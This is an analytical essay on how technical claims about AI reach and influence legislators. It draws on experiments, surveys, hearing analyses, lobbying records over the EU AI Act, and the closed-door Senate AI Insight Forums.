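The most relevant experiment took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received a story about AI, expert information about AI or, as a control, only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions in total.

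One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The expert version gave neutral facts and a fact sheet. The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link to more material, signed up for a webinar on AI policy, or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the control, and stories raised it by 34%. If 10% of the control offices had responded, for instance, the figures would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. With about 2,400 offices in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap that small, so the result shows only that stories did as well as expert information. Emails about ethics also did as well as those about competition.

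Offices responded more in well-resourced legislatures and in states with little experience of AI policy. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes this as a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most.

The experiment measured attention rather than belief. Someone who clicks on a link may disagree with everything on the page, and may be an assistant rather than the legislator. The stories and the expert information also didn't contradict each other, so the results don't show whether a vivid false claim persuades legislators more than a dull correct one. To test how legislators respond to the claim that the black-box problem was solved, researchers could show it to some of them on its own and to others with an expert's rebuttal, then ask both groups about a bill that would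 require testing. The researchers would have to tell everyone the truth afterwards.

### Whom legislators want to hear from

The same researchers and a colleague followed up the emails with a survey, reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff). They invited 7,355 state legislators, and 129 from 44 states took part, or just under 2%. None were from California, and only about 43 were Democrats. Those who responded were probably also more interested in AI than their colleagues, since they chose to answer a survey about it.

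The survey asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. The parties agreed more on narrower questions. Both ranked academics second on ethical and social issues, and third on security and economic competitiveness. Legislators from both parties may therefore listen to a professor who contradicts a company on a specific point.

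Republicans in this small sample were more interested in hearing from companies, but they were about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing the government's own AI capacity and expertise, which it could use to check what the companies said.

Jacobson and colleagues also compared the witnesses on two Colorado bills. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed or asked for radical changes to a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it. That bill passed with more Republican support.

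The academics may have helped, but Republicans might have found the 2022 bill easier to accept anyway because it restricted police and schools rather than private insurers. Two bills aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### A black-box argument that changed a bill

An argument about opacity seems to have changed the text of an Idaho law in 2019. The bill originally required proof that software courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial was free from bias. At the committee hearing, a representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers called algorithmic bias "a theoretical potential problem" and said the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness.

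The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then emphasized transparency more. He complained that there was no way to know how much each factor counted, and said that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The committee narrowly approved the bill. Legislators later removed the requirement to prove a lack of bias and kept public access to the documents behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets. Both chambers passed this version with bipartisan support.

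Jacobson and colleagues have good evidence of influence here because they have the text before and after the change, along with the sponsor's explanation. But other testimony may have mattered too. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. As in the email experiment, a story about a particular case seems to have worked at least as well as a general explanation.

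The "black box" in Idaho was opaque mostly because it was secret, which a legislature can fix by ordering disclosure. Disclosure doesn't make the inner workings of a large language model understandable, so a legislator who has learned from one case could easily misjudge the other.

One of the bill's main advocates headed the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers. These companies lose business when courts release people without bail, so he had an obvious interest in making the software harder to use. His point about trade secrets was still reasonable. A witness's financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

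### How caveats disappear

Even an accurate claim can become inaccurate when legislators repeat it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped the statements by theme and found that senators often took up three ideas from industry: that AI has tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies' success with it serves the nation.

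Leach argues that senators often left out the industry's own qualifications. At the first hearing, for instance, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company hoped to build tools that would one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". A careful statement about interpretability could lose its qualifications in the same way, so that "we can identify some of the concepts in this model" becomes "we can see what this model is thinking".

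Leach illustrates this pattern with selected quotations and doesn't count how often senators kept the caveats. Blumenthal may also have got the idea about cancer elsewhere. And a legislator can believe an optimistic claim about AI and still support regulating it, as Blumenthal did when he later co-sponsored a bill that would have required testing.

The paper's figures on who testified are inconsistent. It lists ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives but elsewhere counts 21 witnesses. Academics weren't always more cautious than industry representatives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who is worried about AI, told the senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

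### What companies do with their advantage

Companies know more about their models than legislators do and can choose what to share. Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied this in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* through 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They focused on regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, lobbying isn't capture if it fails or leads to a good law.

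Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Academic capture, such as a company funding research that suits it, came up in 10. Information management, which includes withholding facts about models, came up in 9. One example was OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Seven interviews covered the influence of status. One researcher said that executives who oppose regulation tend to dismiss outside experts as out of date, and to claim that the people who build AI aren't afraid of it because they understand how it works. But developers can build models without understanding their internal computations, and the leading developers say they lack that understanding.

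A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared such fights to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Claims about interpretability are one example. A legislator who tries to judge whether sparse autoencoders explain a model is likely to lose the argument to someone who has built one. Legislators can more easily ask what harm the model could do, who has tested for it, and whether outsiders can see the results. The answers to these questions also matter more for most of the proposed laws.

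The same former staffer said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because technical staff recognise unworkable rules, or because they share the industry's outlook. Companies fund some of these positions, so both explanations are plausible.

The interviews are better evidence of how industry influences policy than of how much influence it has. Only two were with current or former congressional staff, and none was with anyone then employed by a company developing general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also showed interviewees a list of possible channels of influence before asking which mattered. Most of the experts didn't think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

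*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. Supporters of federal preemption made all three arguments in 2025, and none of them depends on how well anyone understands a model.

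Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the extent of capture. News articles are also a skewed sample, because reporters write about public disputes more often than private meetings or routine cooperation.

### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

Europe has better records of lobbying meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 78% of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that the corporate share in the European Parliament rose from 56% in 2019–22 to 66% in the part of 2023 it covers. For the US, Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

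A count of meetings shows who had the chance to make a claim, but not what they said. Companies may have more meetings partly because there are more companies and they ask more often. Access also didn't guarantee success, since the EU's negotiators agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models in December 2023 despite the lobbying.

Corporate Europe Observatory thinks two European startups, Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany, had the decisive influence against stricter rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who probably knew better than most lobbyists which arguments would persuade his old colleagues. His influence would have come from contacts and national interest as much as from technical knowledge.

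The lobbying continued after the law passed. Kroet (2025) reports on an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl into the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft. Based on interviews and lobbying papers, the groups concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules for advanced AI. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. The Commission could hardly have written rules for testing the models without asking the people who test them, so some of the companies' access was useful as well as risky.

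### Who checks what legislators hear

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, describes the basic difficulty that policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and in AI these are often the dominant companies. Each legislature has ways of getting a second opinion.

In California, committee staff write an analysis of each bill before its hearing, so they can correct a false claim in writing before anyone votes. They corrected the Chamber of Commerce's misreading of SB 1047 this way, and later corrected their own exaggeration about an experiment on Claude. But they are mostly generalists who handle many bills, and they work for the committee. In 2025, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan authored the bill on AI auditors and chaired the Assembly committee whose staff analysed it. Staff in that position can still be fair, but their analysis is not an independent review.

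The European Commission has to justify a major proposal with an impact assessment, which the Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews. The board gave the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and accepted a revised version in March 2021. This review came two years too early to cover the rules on foundation models, which nobody had yet proposed. In Parliament, a member called the rapporteur leads the work on each law, and "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups follow it. A claim that convinces one of them still faces scrutiny from the others, who can consult Parliament's research service. Outside experts have much less chance to reply during the final negotiations, which are private.

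Members of the US Congress can question witnesses in public, invite others who disagree, and send written questions afterwards. They can also ask the Congressional Research Service for a confidential briefing or the Government Accountability Office for a longer study. Until 1995, Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which employed specialists to study technical questions for both parties. Congress stopped funding it that year but never repealed the law that created it.

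The office might not have caught one false sentence in a written statement, because its main reports took many months. It would have been more useful for questions that are hard even for experts, such as whether tests of dangerous capabilities were reliable enough to put into law. Since 2019, a dedicated science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office has done some of this work.

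Legislators can also get technical advice from scientists in their offices or among their colleagues. Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers at NASA, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 through a fellowship for scientists (Wagstaff 2026). State legislators with scientific training often serve as trusted sources for their colleagues, according to Rutgers (2024). Their advice helps most when their training is close to the subject, since a chemist may know no more about neural networks than a lawyer does.

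| Where someone makes the claim | Is it sworn? | Can other experts answer it? | How can someone correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California committee | Usually not | Yes, by letter or as witnesses | A new letter or a later staff analysis |
| EU institutions | No | Yes in consultations, rarely in the final negotiations | A new submission |
| Congressional hearing | Sometimes | Yes, if the committee invites them or accepts their statements | A letter or written answers for the record |
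| Senate AI Insight Forum | No | Yes, but only participants, and in private | Up to the author and the host senators |
| House of Lords inquiry | Normally not | Yes, in their own evidence | Supplementary evidence |

An oath gives legislators limited protection against false technical claims. The Senate Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses, but knowingly lying to a congressional committee's inquiry can be a crime even without an oath. And a person who repeats a false claim about interpretability without checking it may well believe it. The EU's lobbying register requires members to give accurate information, and its main penalty is removal from the register. Deliberately misleading a House of Lords committee can be contempt of Parliament, but an honest mistake isn't.

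The rules on corrections mostly allow people to fix mistakes but don't require them to. In the US House of Representatives, for example, witnesses can make only technical, grammatical and typographical changes to the transcript. This prevents them from changing the substance of their testimony afterward, but it also means that anyone who wants to retract a claim has to send a separate correction, which readers of the original may never see. Legislatures could easily make this less likely by attaching corrections and expert replies to the online copy of a statement.

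### Closed forums and public hearings

Schumer had a reasonable argument for holding the AI Insight Forums instead of ordinary hearings. He wanted experts to talk to one another and look for agreement while "senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. Senators at a hearing usually get a few minutes each and often spend them on speeches. Experts are also more likely than senators to notice a technical error.

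Industry also dominated the forums less than it did the meetings in Brussels. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 108 participants in the first six forums, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. But the balance varied, and the 21 participants at the ninth forum, on national security, included only two civil society groups and one labour union.

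Miller counted 17 participants at the eighth forum, where Casado submitted the claim that the industry had solved the black-box problem. Schumer began by asking each participant to give their probabilities of doom and of a good outcome in 30 seconds or less. The discussion of risks lasted an hour, an average of about three and a half minutes per participant without counting any time the senators spoke. The participants therefore had little time to go through each other's written statements.

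The experts did challenge one another. Participants told Miller that the group quickly rejected the theory, a theme of Casado's statement, that warnings about AI were a ploy for regulatory capture. Miller also reports that Malo Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people need a deeper understanding of how these machines work to avoid losing control of them. If Casado's claim had been true, that understanding would largely have existed already. Miller doesn't mention anyone confronting Casado about his claim.

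Russell told Miller that the people who put the probability of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. At a public hearing, anyone could have checked his claim by comparing each speaker's answer with their employer.

Attendance is another weakness. According to VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*, about 20 senators and 60 staff attended at least part of the second forum. Miller lists only two senators at the eighth besides the four hosts. The other 94 had to rely on secondhand accounts or the written statements, which didn't include the objections people raised in the room. A published transcript would have kept the advantages of Schumer's format and let outside researchers respond, though some participants might have spoken less frankly.

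### Being heard and having an effect

Witness lists, meeting records and published statements can show that a claim reached a legislature, but showing that it had an effect requires evidence that the bill's text or a vote would have been different without it. Suppose a company asks for 100 changes to a bill and gets 40. If legislators would have made 30 of those 40 anyway, because other people wanted them or they were sensible, the company caused only ten.

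The most useful documents are successive drafts of a bill and a record from the time that explains why the text changed. For the "solved" claim, these would be a Senate draft from before December 2023 that required explainability, a later draft that didn't, and a staff memo that cited the claim. No such set of documents is public, but one could exist without having been released, because Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, senators own their office papers, and Senate committees' records usually stay closed for 20 years.

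Researchers can get further in Europe, where Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, through a document request, 134 pages of detailed changes to the AI Act that Meta had sent to EU governments. A researcher could compare these line by line with EU negotiators' table, which sets the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions beside the compromise. A distinctive phrase that appears first in Meta's paper and then in a government's proposal would be good evidence of influence. A shared aim, such as lighter rules for open models, would be much weaker evidence because many others wanted the same thing.

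California publishes each version of a bill, and legislative staff often explain the amendments in their analyses. These records show that legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, and the letters those opponents sent to the committee are usually available too. Private messages to individual legislators are generally exempt from disclosure, so it is harder to learn which argument or opponent persuaded them.

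Votes are harder to explain than texts, because legislators have many reasons for a vote and may not state the real ones. The clearest evidence that a technical claim affected a vote would be a legislator who changed sides on the same text and publicly gave that claim as the reason. Marjorie Taylor Greene came close to this when she turned against the moratorium on state AI laws, but uncertainty about what AI will be able to do was only one of her reasons.
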